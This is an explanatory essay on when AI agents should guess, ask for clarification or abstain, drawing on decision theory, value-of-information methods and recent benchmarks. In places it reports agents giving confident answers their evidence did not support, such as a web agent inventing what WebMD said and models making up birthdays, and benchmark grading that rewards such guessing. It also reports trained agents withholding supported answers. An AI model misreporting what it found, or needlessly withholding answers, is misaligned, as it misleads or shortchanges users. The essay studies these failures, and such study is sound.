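Coding agents are usually judged by whether their final code passes a set of tests. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs that passed and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, worked in a muddled order or failed to check its changes. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and some models moved as many as five places when ranked by the quality of their process instead of their pass rate. The scoring follows fixed rules and compares each run with other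 successful runs at the same task. But it penalizes disorganized work of any kind, so the 10.7% is not an estimate of how often agents guessed.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring lucky guesses by checking whether web agents saw the facts their answers depended on. For each of 220 tasks, people listed what an agent had to verify, such as the price and coverage of a protection plan. An AI judge then compared the list and the agent's answer with screenshots of the pages the agent had visited. The best agent, a version of Gemini, appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks, but the screenshots fully supported its answer in only 48.6%. In 21.8% of tasks it saw the required evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed, and in 12.7% it never saw that evidence. Three people reviewed 27 of the runs in which the judge had found evidence missing, and all three agreed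 with the judge on 25.

In one example, a user asked what the health website WebMD had on burnout. The agent's search returned only loosely related pages, such as one on "diabetes burnout", but the agent confidently reported that WebMD recognized burnout as a real medical condition. A test that checked only outcomes might have passed this answer because it was plausible, although nothing the agent had seen on the site supported it.

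## When to guess and when to ask

A wrong guess can still have been the best choice at the time. This depends on how likely the agent was to be right, how valuable success was, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time, effort or money it would have taken to find out first. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, combines these factors into a rule.

### The odds at which a guess pays

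Suppose an agent's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. Acting correctly gains *G*, acting wrongly loses *L*, and doing nothing leaves things as they are. The agent can also ask someone who knows the answer, which costs *c*, and then act correctly. On average, the three options are worth:

- guess: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- ask first: *G* − *c*
- do nothing: 0

Comparing the first and third lines, guessing beats doing nothing when

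*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Comparing the first two, guessing beats asking when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) < *c*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*).

Both thresholds contain *G* + *L* because it is the difference in value between success and failure. If the burden of asking is less than *G*, the second threshold is higher, so an agent should guess only above it and otherwise ask. If the burden is more than *G*, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should choose between guessing and doing nothing.

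For example, a coding agent might have to delete records from one of two databases with similar names. Deleting the right records saves the user 10 minutes, and answering a question takes the user 2 minutes. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the user loses 10 minutes undoing the mistake if there is a backup, and 990 minutes, or about two working days, if there is none.

| Chance of being right | Guess, with backup | Guess, no backup | Ask first |
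|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −490 | 8 |
| 80% | 6 | −190 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | −40 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9 | 8 |

If there is a backup, the agent should guess when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Without a backup, the threshold rises to 99.8%. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore guess if there is a backup and ask if there isn't, even though it knows just as much about the databases in both cases.

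If the user is away, an answer might take 12 minutes, which is more time than the job is worth. The agent should then guess if it is more than 50% sure and there is a backup. Without a backup, it should leave both databases alone unless it is more than 99% sure. In an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers, *L* is zero, so any guess is better than leaving the answer blank.

The person who answers may be mistaken, or the agent may misunderstand the answer. If the agent acts on an answer that is right with probability *r*, asking is worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L* − *c*, and it is better than guessing when (*r* − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*. In the case without a backup, even a 99% reliable answer leaves the agent 2 minutes worse off on average than doing nothing. Making a backup first would be better, because it reduces *L* from 990 minutes to 10.

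In the cases so far, it was certain that the user wanted something done. This may be uncertain when a system offers help unprompted. If the system asks and the user says no, it does nothing, so asking is worth *pG* − *c*, where *p* is the probability that the user wants the action. The system should do nothing if *p* is below *c*/*G*, act without asking if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*, and ask in between. If the gain and the loss are 10 minutes each and the question takes 2 minutes, the system should ask when *p* is between 20% and 80%.

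Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derives thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The thresholds varied with the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A rushed user loses more if the program doesn't help, so it can act when it is less sure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the most likely week instead of filling in an appointment.

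### What a fact is worth

An agent should spend no more on learning a fact than its value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do by learning the fact before it decides. With a backup and an 80% chance of being right, guessing is worth 6 minutes and knowing the right database is worth 10, so the fact is worth 4 minutes, more than the 2 minutes a question takes. At 95%, the fact is worth only 1 minute, so the agent shouldn't ask. Whenever guessing is the best alternative to asking, the value of a fact that settles the matter is (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*). Setting this equal to *c* gives the same threshold for guessing as before.

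*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of an agent's task as a special case of this idea, which it traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Howard's paper, "Information Value Theory", was reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In it, he imagines a clairvoyant who will reveal any unknown quantity for a fee. The highest fee worth paying is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. This figure is useful because no real survey or experiment on that quantity can be worth more.

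Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know its cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. All values in each range are equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value of the information |
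|---|---|---|
| nothing | 27/96 | – |
| the company's own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| the lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

A company bidding for a contract is only twice as uncertain about the rival bid as about its own cost, but learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it, or stay out if that price is too low. Knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its bid a little, and it may still lose the contract. Uncertainty about a fact is therefore a poor guide to the value of learning it. That value depends on how much the answer would improve the decision, and is zero if the decision would stay the same.

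An agent that asks about everything it doesn't know will waste a lot of its user's time. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) accounts for this in Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent has to make a plan and a human operator has notes that the agent lacks. Each plan is the solution to an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stays unknown, and human raters don't have to judge which questions were worth asking. The test also has controls for facts that make no difference to the plan.

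Outside such a test, the agent has to estimate the value of a question itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do this in steps. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no. For each possible answer, it estimates how likely the answer is and how it would change the probabilities, and the method works out how good the best action would then be. Written out, the value of a question *q* is

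VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*)

where the *y*'s are the possible answers, *b* is the agent's current set of probabilities and *V* is the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule treats a guess about an animal and a medical diagnosis alike, unless someone tunes the level for each. Dong and colleagues tested both, giving 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. They also tested flight booking and online shopping tasks. Their method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

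The method depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. If the coding agent has a backup and an 80% chance of being right but puts the chance at 95%, it will guess and save an average of 6 minutes, when asking would have saved 8. An overconfident agent underestimates the value of asking because it doesn't expect the answer to change anything. Joshi's chess experiments show that overconfidence can be far worse than in this example.

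An agent can also get facts without asking a person. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, use the term "epistemic actions" for anything an agent does to improve its evidence, including searching, putting its existing evidence into a clearer form, and running a small experiment. In the database example, the agent could check when each database was last used, which takes seconds and none of the user's time. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a value-of-information rule can only rank the actions an agent has. An agent without access to the usage logs can't check them, however accurately it estimates how useful they would be.

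### Trial and error in the Michigan game

Peng and colleagues do not calculate when guessing pays in their game, but the answer follows from their rules. A wrong placement does no damage except to use up a move. Suppose an object belongs in one of *k* bins within reach, all equally likely, and the agent tries them in turn. By Li and colleagues' formula, with one correct option, it needs

(*k* + 1)/2

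placements on average. Finding out from its partner takes three moves: the question, the reply and the placement. If the partner volunteers the clue, it takes two.

| Possible bins | Trial and error | Trial and error, partner idle | Ask | Partner volunteers the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

By this count, trial and error takes fewer moves than asking when there are up to four possible bins, and the same number when there are five. The game has only four corners, so an agent trying to save moves should never ask about a single object. Even if the object could belong in any corner and each agent has to try the corners on its own side, the two agents need an average of 2.5 placements if the object starts in the common bin.

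The third column accounts for the agents taking turns. If the partner has nothing useful to do between attempts, it has to pass, which also uses a step. Trial and error then beats asking only when two bins are left. Asking wastes fewer of the partner's turns because the partner uses its turn to reply.

Volunteering a clue takes fewer steps than asking for one. Peng and colleagues report that unprompted sharing often gave shorter solutions in the planner-generated training games, so they added games that were one or two steps longer than necessary to give the models enough examples of both sharing and asking.

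The count also assumes that each reply settles exactly one object, but some replies settle more or fewer. Agent 1's clue about the bear settles all three objects for Agent 2 in a single message. A clue that two objects share a column settles no objects when neither agent knows where either one goes.

Some of the wrong random guesses logged under provide and seek, where agents can always ask, may have been sensible. This also fits the games with 30 human partners, where agents that could not talk needed about as many steps as agents that could.

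The balance changes once a refusal costs more than a move. If each one costs as much as *m* moves, trial and error costs 1 + *m*(*k* − 1)/2 on average, and it beats asking only when

*m* < 4/(*k* − 1).

With two bins, asking is better than guessing when a refusal uses up more than four moves. With four bins, the threshold falls to one and a third moves.

Now suppose that a wrong placement cannot be undone and ends the game. The agent gets one try, and with two bins it loses half the time. Asking takes two extra moves but never loses, provided the reply is correct and settles the matter. If finishing the game is worth *W* moves, asking is better when

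*W*(1 − 1/*k*) > 2,

which for two bins means any game worth more than four moves. Players who will spend up to 30 steps on a game presumably value finishing it more highly than that. The same agent with the same two bins should therefore guess if the environment refuses wrong moves and ask if it lets them stand.

### Collaborative Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a game where evidence builds up more gradually than in the Michigan game and nearly every action is a guess to some degree. They made a cooperative two-player version of Battleship, a game about finding ships hidden on a grid. The captain sees only the squares uncovered so far and on each turn either fires at a square or asks the spotter a question. The spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no, so the captain can't just ask where all the ships are.

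The board has 64 squares and four ships, each two to five squares long. The captain tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible, and can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 questions. Questions don't count as shots.

Grand and colleagues wrote three aids for language models playing captain that all use a running estimate of what the board might look like. There are about a billion valid boards (2³⁰), too many to check every question against, so the program uses a random sample. It discards boards that conflict with what the captain can see and gives each of the others a weight. After an answer, it multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it disagrees, because the spotter is wrong about one time in ten. For example, if 50 of 100 equally weighted boards have a ship in row C and the spotter answers that row C has one, those 50 boards then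 hold 90% of the weight.

The first aid chooses questions. The language model proposes several, another step turns each into a short computer program, and the program runs on every sampled board to find the probability *p* of a yes. The best question is the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about the board. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability *x* is measured in bits as

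H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

and is highest, at 1 bit, when *x* is one half. If the spotter errs with probability ε, the expected information gain is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H(ε).

The first term is the uncertainty about the spotter's answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by the spotter's mistakes. When ε is 0.1, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.531 bits, which is the maximum. A question whose true answer is yes for only a tenth of the boards gains 0.21 bits, and one whose true answer is already certain gains nothing.

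The second aid chooses shots by adding up the weights of all boards with a ship on a given square and firing at the square with the highest total. The third decides between asking and shooting by looking one step ahead. It takes the best question and works out how likely the best shot would be to hit after the answer, averaged over yes and no. The captain asks if

0.95 × (chance of a hit after asking) > (chance of a hit now)

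and otherwise shoots. The factor of 0.95 makes a hit next turn count slightly less than a hit now. Early on, the best shot might have a 30% chance of hitting and a question might raise that to 40%. Since 0.95 × 40% is 38%, the captain should ask. After a hit, the next square along might have a 70% chance, which a question would raise only to 72%. That counts as 68.4%, so the captain should shoot.

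### How people and models played

For comparison, 42 people played 126 games in pairs. Each model variant then played 54 games on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the spotter. The main score, F1, combines the share of shots that hit (precision, *P*) with the share of ship squares found (recall, *R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect game scores 1. People found 97% of the ship squares, but more than half of their shots missed.

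| Captain | F1 | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 |
| Program that takes the likeliest shot and never asks | 0.614 | 0 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 |
| with question aid | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 |
| with shot aid | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 |
| with both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.479 |
| with all three aids | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 |
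| with question aid | 0.471 | 14.3 | 0.476 |
| with shot aid | 0.727 | 12.0 | 0.348 |
| with both | 0.753 | 11.6 | 0.501 |
| with all three aids | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 |
| with question and shot aids | 0.722 | 7.2 | 0.499 |

The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, a small open model from Meta, used nearly all of their 15 questions but scored far lower than people and GPT-5, who asked about 8. The captain could already have worked out the answers to 18.5% of Llama's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. The question aid nearly eliminated these useless questions and raised the information per question by more than half, but it added only 0.026 to Llama's score and 0.021 to GPT-4o's.

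The shot aid added 0.318 for one model and 0.277 for the other. Both had been getting useful answers and then firing at poor squares. A program that asked no questions and always took the shot most likely to hit easily beat both models and matched the human players. Under the Michigan categories, much of the weak models' trouble looks more like faulty reasoning than missing information.

Questions helped captains that could use the answers. With the shot aid, Llama scored 0.071 more than the program that never asked, and GPT-4o scored 0.113 more. Better questions added another 0.056 for Llama and 0.026 for GPT-4o. Human pairs that asked more also tended to score higher, though they may have been trying harder.

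The rule for deciding whether to ask or shoot added 0.023 for Llama and 0.029 for GPT-4o. It changed when they asked but didn't make them ask less, as both went up to 15 questions. The weaker models tended to use their questions at the start, before any shots had shown where a question would be most useful. With the rule, they spread their questions out, as people and GPT-5 did without help.

With all three aids, both weaker models beat the human players in about 82% of comparisons on the same board, and beat GPT-5 in 67%. Llama's 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 without the aids. The question and shot aids did not significantly improve GPT-5's play, and Grand and colleagues did not test it with the third because of the cost. The aids may therefore matter less for newer models, except as a way to save money.

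Asking also helps only if the spotter answers reliably. In a separate test, 15 models answered 931 questions that human captains had asked, 92.5% of which people had answered correctly. Answering directly, OpenAI's o3 got 92.8% right, but GPT-4o-mini got only 52.5%. By the formula above, a captain who asks such an unreliable spotter a perfectly chosen question gains only about 0.002 bits, which is almost no information. Having the models reason step by step and write a short program to compute each answer raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average.

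An accurate answer can also mislead when the question is ambiguous. One human captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", was told yes, and repeatedly missed in that area. The captain then accused the spotter of lying, but the spotter had taken the question to include square A2.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of *Guess Who?* in which a wrong guess ends the game. The player can ask up to eight yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 characters. An immediate guess would succeed 1% of the time, while seven questions that each halve the field can tell 128 characters apart. There was no penalty for asking questions within the limit, so the researchers dropped the rule for choosing between asking and guessing and had the models use all eight questions before guessing. GPT-4o won 61.7% of games alone and 90.0% with the question and guess aids.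 The same aids raised Llama-4-Scout's win rate from 30.0% to 72.4%. The models could not guess too early, so their losses came from poor questions, poor use of the answers, or wrong answers.

### Where the method stops working

Looking one step ahead can undervalue facts that are useful only in combination. In Howard's example, knowing both the cost and the rival bid was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The effect is stronger in the Michigan game, where Agent 1 needs both of Agent 2's clues to place the key and neither helps alone. An agent that considers only the key and looks one question ahead would give each clue a value of zero and never ask. Planning further ahead would fix this, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows so fast that exact planning is impractical in most real problems.

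A more basic limit is that the method needs a way to generate possible worlds. In Battleship, a programmer can write a few rules that generate every legal board, and each question has a definite answer on each board. Without such a generator, the program can't calculate how likely a question is to be answered yes, how much information it would gain, or how likely a shot is to hit. Grand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents might learn a generator, for instance by writing one as code.

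When a user asks an agent to delete some records, nobody has a complete list of what the user might have meant. The agent can use a language model to generate one, as Dong and colleagues do, but the list may omit the true meaning. If it includes only the two databases with similar names, and the user meant a third, the agent will base every later calculation on the wrong options.

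## Grading and training that reward guessing

An agent that followed the thresholds above would guess less as the penalty for mistakes grew. Most tests of language models, however, don't deduct points for mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests encourage guessing, because a model that guesses scores higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

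"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Why guessing wins on a test

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and found that nine mark each response right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

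Under right-or-wrong marking, which takes no marks off for wrong answers, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. At least one possible response must be right, so the responses' probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be above zero. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about 2.7 right on average and make about 997 false statements.

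Developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so a change that makes a model answer "I don't know" more often can look like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. O4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy alone. When the questions stated how answers would be marked, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower score had come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

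This last step has the weakest support. The comparison shows that the incentive exists, but testing this step directly would mean training the same model under two marking schemes and comparing how often each version guesses.

Models have guesses to offer in the first place because of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text in a certain weak sense, then approximately

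error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

where the misclassification rate is how often the model would misjudge whether a statement is valid, given an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If nothing in the training text reveals a person's birthday, the model can only judge proposed dates by chance. It will misjudge half of them, so nearly every date it produces will be wrong. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know", but right-or-wrong marking gives developers little reason to complete the job.

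### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. This is the earlier threshold for guessing over doing nothing, with a gain of 1 and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*).

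| Threshold | Penalty | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

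Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the American SAT exam once used. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A single model can then score best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often scores best if the penalty is small, and one that abstains often scores best if it is large.

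Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a safeguard. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The results below are for questions that did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores, since with a penalty of 1 the score is the share right minus the share wrong.

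| Model | Right | Right, with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. It also appeared to help when the question stated that there was no penalty, but in that case the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, so the result doesn't show whether abstaining helps.

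Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated it, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know". The models could adjust to the rules but still overestimated how often they were right.

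### Objections and replies

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat grading as only one of four sources of hallucination. The others are the limits of computation and learning, flaws in training data, and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They also argue that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof takes all the models that a program could list, pairs each with a different question, and defines the right answer to that question as something other than the model's answer. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

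OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The paper describes a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The article's claim is compatible with the proof by Mohsin and colleagues, which counts an abstention as an error whenever a right answer exists. The proof shows that no model can answer every question, not that a model has to guess when it can't answer.

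Better models and web search should leave fewer occasions to guess, but they won't make models more likely to abstain on the questions that remain. OpenAI answers the objection that guessing will fade with these improvements by saying that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size. Right-or-wrong marking also still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty might still guess in ordinary use. The scheme also treats all errors alike, though a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Their definition of an error also leaves out mistakes about facts that only the user knows. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate but not what they wanted. Many of the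 guesses agents make for their users are about such facts.

### How often models guess when they don't know

AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are no longer the newest, but the figures show that leading models can differ widely in how readily they guess.

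A model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers. A model that is right on 90% of questions and guesses on 60% of the rest gets 6% of all questions wrong. One that is right on 40% and guesses on only 20% of the rest gets 12% wrong. The website therefore errs in dividing GPT-5.5's 86% rate by its 57% accuracy to get 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so the correct ratio is about 0.65. Like the Michigan label, the rate misses lucky guesses.

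### From answers to actions

Much of the argument applies to agents. SWE-bench, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks, tests whether a coding agent's changes to a program work. An agent that says it is unsure scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails, so an agent that has to choose between guessing and stopping should guess. The score also ignores any damage that the tests don't check for.

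The argument is weaker when the agent can ask. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as an abstention because the tests they discuss end with the model's reply, but an agent can continue after it gets an answer. If it has a 25% chance of choosing correctly now and a 90% chance after asking, asking is better even under right-or-wrong marking. Such marking favours guessing over asking only if nobody can answer, if the question uses up steps the agent needs, or if the agent can try again after a mistake, as it can in the Michigan game.

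A single penalty is also a poor fit for an agent that may open a file one moment and delete a database the next.

Some tests of agents do give credit for not acting. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, gave agents a software project along with a code change or a reported gap in the user documentation. The agent had to decide whether the documentation needed an edit and, if so, write it. In 87 of the 292 cases, the right decision was to leave it alone. The overall score is

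*C* = 2*DN*/(*D* + *N*)

where *D* is the average quality of the edits in cases that needed one and *N* is the percentage of the other cases in which the agent correctly made no edit. An agent that always edits has an *N* of zero and therefore scores zero, as does an agent that never edits.

This changed the ranking. On the 117 cases used for the main results, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest *D* of seven agents but came last overall, because it made edits in 25 of the 35 cases that needed none. Claude Opus 4.8 made only five such edits, but it missed 17 of the 82 needed updates, while GPT-5.5 missed three.

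Deciding that no edit is needed is different from admitting that a fact is missing, because an agent can often work out from the project's files whether an edit is needed. A separate audit of 1,267 edits bears more directly on guessing. In 33.1% of them, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions.

### How the Michigan agents learned to guess

Models can also learn to guess by imitation, without being scored. Peng and colleagues trained their small models on 1,000 solutions from the planner with about 10 steps each, which gave roughly 10,000 examples of a situation and the planner's next action. This kind of training makes a model more likely to take the planner's action, whether the planner had deduced it or was trying bins in turn because it had no informed move left. Peng and colleagues report that several models learned to try one bin after another.

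The prompts also encouraged guessing. Besides the sample thought about trying a random move, the prompt for agents that could not talk had a second sample thought about two objects known to share a row. In the second, the agent knows neither object's position, so it supposes that both belong in the top row and starts by moving one to the top left. In contrast, one of GPT-4o's prompts included an instruction to be "fully convinced" of an action before making a move.

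Without communication, both Llama models did far better when they gave only their actions than when they also wrote out their reasoning.

| Model, no communication | Success without written reasoning | Success with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81.33% | 33.33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 84.67% | 38.33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.67% | 39.67% |

Under provide and seek, written reasoning had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1, raising its success rate from 27.33% to 58.67%.

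Peng and colleagues explain that without communication or written reasoning, the game consists only of moving objects and guessing, and that the Llama models memorized which moves tend to follow which. They did not test this explanation separately. Their results for larger games suggest that the models learned a general habit rather than particular sequences of moves. In games with seven or eight objects, more than in any training example, Llama 3.1 without communication succeeded 72.5% of the time without written reasoning and 31% of the time with it. A habit such as trying the next bin after a refusal would work in a game of any size. Writing a reason for each move might disrupt that habit, because there is no good reason to prefer one untried bin to another.

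Qwen2.5 learned from the same planner's solutions but did slightly worse without written reasoning than with it. So the examples alone don't explain the Llama models' success, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model.

### Training agents to find out first

Training can also make agents less likely to answer too soon. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which tests whether search agents have enough evidence when they answer. The evidence at each step gets one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, and counts as good only if it gets both. The researchers compared a small Qwen2.5 model, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

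| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Reinforcement learning nearly halved the share of runs with premature answers, even though such training mainly aims at correct final answers. This makes sense for agents that can search, since searching more improves their chance of being right. The trained agents were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence. But they also became more likely to withhold an answer that the evidence supported.

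The results cover 28,493 runs, so Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label the evidence, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts. Some of the premature answers may have come from the model's memory rather than guessing, though the 8.4% accuracy suggests memory was rarely enough.

Shao and colleagues also removed questions on which an agent received full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. For example, an agent could get full marks for answering "John von Neumann" when asked who developed the CPU, although the text it had found did not name a single developer.

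Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models specifically to decide when they know enough. In their medical task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and the trained model decides after each answer whether to continue. When it stops, a separate model makes the diagnosis. The aim is to maximize the expected value of

γ*ᵗ* × *r*

where *t* is the step at which the model stops, *r* is the reward for the diagnosis, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later diagnoses worth less. If γ is 0.95 and the chance of a correct diagnosis is 80%, another question is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 84%.

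A model that only imitated successful conversations might learn to stop because a conversation was long or sounded confident. To prevent this, Liu, Qu and colleagues built pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer. They found exchanges that raised the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation ending with that exchange "terminate". They then replaced the exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled that version "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and the model trained on both the labels and the explanations.

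They report that the method made information gathering more efficient and raised success rates in medical diagnosis and maths, compared with other fine-tuning methods. The method needs training cases with known answers, because the researchers have to measure how often the diagnostic model succeeds after each exchange.

One version for the medical task added reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

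- +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50%, or continuing when it was lower
- −1 for the opposite decision in either case

This reward is the same for stopping at 51% as at 99%, and it penalizes a premature diagnosis no more than an unnecessary question. For a disease that is dangerous to miss, the cut-off should be much higher.

Rewards that discourage guessing can go too far. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that is 80% sure of everything will learn to say nothing, although it would be right four times out of five. Rewarding success without penalizing questions leads an agent to ask too many, which is the opposite of the problem with right-or-wrong marking. If another question carries no penalty and the answer can't mislead the agent, asking never lowers its expected reward, so it has no reason to stop asking while it has any doubt. In the objective used by Liu, Qu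 and colleagues, a γ below 1 provides this penalty.

Training may be able to improve abstention without rewarding it directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models often noticed a missing fact and answered anyway, and that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention on underspecified tasks.

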